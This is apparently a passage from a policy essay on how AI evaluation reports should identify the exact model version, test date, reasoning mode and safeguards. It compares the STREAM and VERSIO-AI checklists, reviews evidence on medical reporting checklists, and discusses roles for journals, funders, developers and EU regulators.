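To meet the minimum, a developer must state which versions it tested, label any that are identical to the released model, and state whether each version had all of the released model's safeguards or a reduced set. This is enough for the full point if one of the tested versions is the released model. If the developer tested only earlier or alternative versions, it must also estimate how their capabilities differ from those of the released model. It can describe the versions once for the whole report, but it must label each evaluation with the versions used.

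The rule exists because developers often test a model while they are still training it. McCaslin and colleagues note that earlier snapshots may be substantially different from the released model, and often weaker. A reassuring result for a checkpoint tested in May could therefore understate the risks of the model released in July, and a reader who doesn't know there were two versions has no reason to suspect this.

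A version without safeguards may not show the most a model can do. OpenAI's report on its o1 model included two chemical and biological tests in which the version with safeguards scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the training used to remove refusals may damage performance, and they recommend testing both versions.

The criterion is lenient about how a developer estimates the difference between versions. The developer can run both on a benchmark that neither has saturated, describe the main differences in training, or give a short verbal judgment, such as "We expect the final model to be slightly more capable." Any of these could earn the full point. Scores for both versions on the same test would give readers much more information and would usually take little extra work, since developers run such tests anyway.

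STREAM also covers the model that grades the answers. To meet its minimum, a developer that uses an automated grader has to name the grader's base model, and McCaslin and colleagues give "GPT-4o" and "Gemini 2.5" as examples. These names don't identify a snapshot. If the grader changes between two evaluations, the scores can change even though the tested model is the same, so evaluators should also report the grader's exact identifier. The template at the end of the paper does have room for the grader's version.

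### Two different cores for VERSIO-AI

VERSIO-AI's 13 items fall into four blocks.

| Block | Items |
|---|---|
| Identification | 1. Exact version; 2. Provider and access method; 3. Test dates |
| Tier and comparison | 4. Tier and reason for choosing it; 5. Declared frame of the claim; 6. Models used for comparison |
| Configuration | 7. Reasoning mode; 8. Reasoning effort; 9. Tools and retrieval; 10. Harness; 11. Prompting |
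| Evaluation and interpretation | 12. Sampling settings and number of runs; 13. Match between conclusions and evidence |

Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it fails any of three items, which they call the Core 3: the exact model version (item 1), the declared frame (item 5) and, for models that have one, the reasoning mode (item 7). In the declared frame, authors state whether their claim is about the strongest models available, models as people typically use them, or one tier. The frame has to fit the model tested. A paper that tests gpt-5.4-mini fails item 5 if it presents the result as a finding about the frontier, but passes if it presents it as a finding about a model in everyday use.

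VERSIO-AI also has a separate specification, with a template for journals' submission sites, that sets a different rule. Its grounds for rejection are items 1 and 3, the exact version and the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor say they have not yet reconciled the two rules, so a journal adopting VERSIO-AI today would have to choose between them.

Version and date are the better pair for repeating a test. Under Item 1, evaluators report the most exact identifier the provider makes available, which is sometimes an alias. A paper that reports "deepseek-chat, reasoning off, a claim about everyday use" satisfies the Core 3, but "deepseek-chat" has referred to at least ten releases. If the paper also gives the date, a second team might be able to find out which release was tested.

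A report that gives only the model's version and the test date doesn't specify the reasoning mode, but a second team can often identify it by running the test with reasoning on and off and seeing which score matches. The team can't recover a missing date this way, because it can't rerun the test on past days.

The Core 3 is more useful to someone who only wants to interpret the result. A doctor who reads that a model failed at diagnosis won't rerun the test, but she needs to know whether the model was a small one with its reasoning switched off, and whether the authors think their result applies to stronger models. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that identifiers such as gpt-5.4-mini already reveal the tier, but a doctor may not know what "mini" implies, which the declared frame spells out.

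A better core would combine version, date and reasoning mode. Authors know all three, and readers often can't find them out unless the paper reports them. An editor can also quickly check that they are there. The declared frame requires judgment, and two editors could easily disagree about whether a claim fits a model. Gringras and Salahshoor expect public comments to change item 5. The frame seems better suited to peer review, where authors can answer an objection, than to a rule for automatic rejection. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the core should also include the safeguards, which VERSIO-AI leaves out entirely.

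### A methods paragraph, before and after

The following paragraphs are illustrations. The model, the study and all the numbers are invented.

Before:

> We evaluated Juniper, a state-of-the-art AI model, on 200 pharmacology questions. Default settings were used.

After:

> We tested juniper-3-mini-2026-05-12, the smaller of the two Juniper 3 models, because our hospital's pharmacists use it. Our conclusions apply to this model in that setting, not to the strongest models available. We sent 200 questions through the developer's API from 8 to 10 September 2026, using our own script. We set reasoning effort to "high", limited each answer to 32,000 tokens and kept the default temperature of 1.0. We used no system prompt or tools. We asked each question three times, each in a new conversation. The developer's standard safeguards were on, and we did not try to get around them. The model refused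 4 of the 600 requests, and we counted these as wrong. Every reply carried the identifier we had requested. This snapshot has been publicly available since 19 May 2026. We tested no other model. The supplement contains the prompt, the script and all 600 answers.

The longer version would satisfy most of VERSIO-AI, and it adds the safeguards and the relation to the public model, as called for in STREAM. The authors also logged the identifier returned with each answer, which takes one line of code. They could copy most of the paragraph's facts from the script, which needed them to run.

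An institute that tested the model before release would replace the sentence about public availability:

> We tested a checkpoint that the developer calls juniper-3-mini-rc2, dated 2 May 2026, without the biology filter used in the public version. On a separate set of 400 chemistry questions, this checkpoint scored 61% and the released model 64%.

If the developer objects to printing the internal name, the institute can describe the checkpoint and leave the name with a third party.

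A study in which participants bring their own chatbot needs a different record, because the researchers don't control the model and may never learn which snapshot was used. They can't expect participants to know what a snapshot is, but participants can copy what they see on the screen. A short form for each session could look like this, again with invented entries.

| Question | Example answer |
|---|---|
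| When did the session start and end? | 14 September 2026, 10:05 to 11:40 |
| Which product and plan? | Juniper app, free plan |
| What model name did the screen show? | "Juniper 3" |
| Which mode did you choose? | "Auto" |
| Were web search and memory on? | Search on, memory off |
| Did the app announce a change of model? | Yes, to "Juniper 3 mini" at 11:20 |
| Did you save the conversation? | Yes |

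"Don't know" should be an acceptable answer, because forcing participants to guess would make the record look better than it is. A screenshot of the model menu would be a useful check. The paper could then report: "Of 120 participants, 64 used Juniper, 38 used Larch, 11 used other products and 7 did not record one. We can't identify the snapshots, and our results describe the chatbots these participants chose in September 2026."

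In an uplift study, researchers choose the model and should use the fuller paragraph. McCaslin and colleagues warn that STREAM isn't enough for such studies and refer researchers to guidelines from medicine, including CONSORT, the standard for reporting randomised clinical trials.

### Do checklists change what authors write?

CONSORT is also the best-studied precedent. In a 2012 Cochrane review, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials to compare medical journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that didn't. Reporting was better in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

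The largest difference was in allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. The pooled ratio was 1.81, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.61. The ratio was 1.59 for the method of generating the random sequence and 1.61 for the sample size calculation. Reporting of the background, which nearly all trials include anyway, was only 7% better.

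If a checklist increased the reporting of test dates in language-model papers by the same factor of 1.81, the share of papers that state the date would rise from 18.4% to about 33%, and about two-thirds would still omit it.

Even that may be optimistic, because the review compared journals that had chosen to endorse CONSORT with journals that hadn't. The endorsing journals may already have had stricter editors and more careful authors, and fewer than one in ten of the evaluations adjusted for such differences.

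A randomised experiment at the journal *PLOS ONE* avoided this problem and had a much more discouraging result. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) divided 1,689 manuscripts about animal experiments into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to submit a completed ARRIVE checklist for animal research and handled the other group as usual. No manuscript in either group complied fully. Compliance clearly improved on only one of the checklist's many subitems, the description of how the animals were kept, where it rose from 52.1% to 74.1%.

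Journals published by the *Nature* group had somewhat more success after May 2013, when they introduced a checklist for life-science papers and had their editors follow up on it. A team led by Macleod found that the share of papers reporting a full set of four basic precautions against bias rose from zero to about 16%, while the share among similar papers in other journals hardly changed. This wasn't a randomised comparison, but together with the *PLOS ONE* experiment it suggests that a checklist does little unless someone compares it with the paper.

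McCaslin and colleagues call the reproducibility checklist introduced at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 perhaps the most successful reporting standard in machine learning. Pineau and colleagues, who ran the conference's reproducibility programme, reported that nearly 75% of accepted papers came with code that year, compared with just under 50% the year before. The increase can't be credited to the checklist alone, because the conference introduced a policy encouraging code sharing at the same time, and sharing code was already becoming more common across the field.

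There is no comparable evidence yet for model identity. The audit of leading medical journals scored papers against MI-CLEAR-LLM, but they were published before the checklist, so the audit is a baseline and can't show the checklist's effect. Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate how much VERSIO-AI would change. They plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, and acknowledge that linking any improvement to the checklist would need a separate study. A journal could run that study cheaply by asking a random half of its authors for the version, date and reasoning mode at submission, and counting how many published papers from each half include them.

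### Burden and box-ticking

Authors already complain about forms, and a medical researcher could now face MI-CLEAR-LLM, TRIPOD-LLM, REFINE and VERSIO-AI for one paper, all of which include the model version. Reuel and colleagues argue that manual forms duplicate work evaluators have already done for other documents, and that researchers and companies have been slow to adopt them. They designed Evaluation Cards to be useful even when many fields are empty.

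Identifying the model takes much less work than completing a whole checklist. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the Core 3 takes about 500 characters, or two sentences. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all of their criteria and found that many need only a few sentences. Most of the work comes from reconstructing the details months later, when the researcher who ran the test has left and nobody remembers which model the app was using. Evaluation software could avoid this by recording the identifier, date, address and settings during the test, in a format that every journal accepts.

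Box-ticking is the more serious objection, as the *PLOS ONE* experiment shows. An author who has written only "ChatGPT" can still tick "yes" to "Did you report the model version?" This is harder if the author has to paste the identifier into a text field, which the journal's software can then check against a list of known identifiers. If the author enters "ChatGPT", the form can display a message that this is a product, with fields for the date, the plan and the name on the screen.

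McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent superficial answers by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, they ask about the question-writers' expertise instead of whether a report describes how a test was developed. Five people scored two real model reports with a late draft, and the team used their feedback to clarify criteria. REFINE asks authors to mark each item as fully, partly or not reported and to give its location in the paper, so a reviewer can find it quickly.

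These designs can't stop an author from entering a false identifier or using a reseller that supplies a different model. They also can't fix a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can meet their standard even when the evaluation it describes is highly flawed. But a precise identifier at least lets critics run a better test on the same model, as Narayanan and Kapoor did with GPT-4.

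### Who could require it?

**Journals and conferences** can act fastest on academic studies. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest adding the core items to submission sites and asking reviewers to confirm that the reported configuration supports the conclusions. Evidence from medicine suggests the second step matters more. An editorial assistant could check three fields in a minute or two and return the paper if one is empty. But journals can't set requirements for company system cards or government reports, which contain most of the safety evaluations that policymakers read.

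**Funders** can require disclosure as a condition of a grant. They can also pay for API access, since researchers without a budget for it may have to test a free app whose snapshot they can't name. Gringras and Salahshoor propose that funders do both. This would only affect funded research, and their data don't show how much of the literature is funded.

**Contracts between developers and outside evaluators** are the most direct way to require this reporting for safety evaluations. The evaluator knows the prompts, the harness and the dates, but only the developer can say how the tested checkpoint differs from the model it later releases. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that evaluators fill in the parts of a report that they know best. A contract could go further by requiring the developer to supply an identifier for every version it provides, a list of the active safeguards, and a notice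 after launch if the released weights differ from those tested. It could also give the evaluator the right to publish the identifier once the model is public.

An evaluator has little bargaining power if a competitor will accept worse terms. Several institutes could adopt the same clause together to make it harder for a developer to choose the one that asks for least.

**Developers** could help every other party without waiting for a rule. They could give each snapshot a permanent identifier, publish a dated history of every alias, and show the snapshot's name in the app, perhaps with a "copy model details" button that adds the mode and date. A doctor testing a chatbot could then paste one line into her paper. She can't report the snapshot if the app doesn't show it, even if a journal's checklist requires it, so showing it would probably improve academic reporting more than anything journals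 could do alone.

Developers could also improve their own reports. Reuel and colleagues applied Evaluation Cards to more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same result, the outside party reported 16.6% of these settings and the developer reported none. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

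**Regulators** can reach companies that journals and funders can't. The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), in English the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its transparency chapter commit to keeping each model's documentation up to date and giving relevant information to companies that build on the model. The chapter comes with a form for recording a unique model name, a list of the public versions that name covers and, where available, evidence of authenticity, such as a hash of the model's files or the address of the service.

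The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to the most capable models, requires developers to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe the versions on the market or about to be, including differences in their safeguards. It must also explain how the developer drew out the model's capabilities in evaluations and how the scores compare across versions and test settings. A developer could hardly make that comparison without recording which version produced each score.

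The Code therefore comes close to STREAM's criterion, but mainly for the regulator's benefit. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer may remove sensitive details. The Code doesn't require that summary to give an exact identifier beside each result. Requiring this would be a small change, because the information should already be in the full report. The Code also doesn't bind universities or think tanks that test someone else's model.

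Government evaluators can change their own practice without a new law. An institute such as AISI could require every result it publishes to include the model's exact identifier, the test dates and the state of the safeguards, or to explain why any of these is missing. Companies would then know the terms before agreeing to have their models tested.
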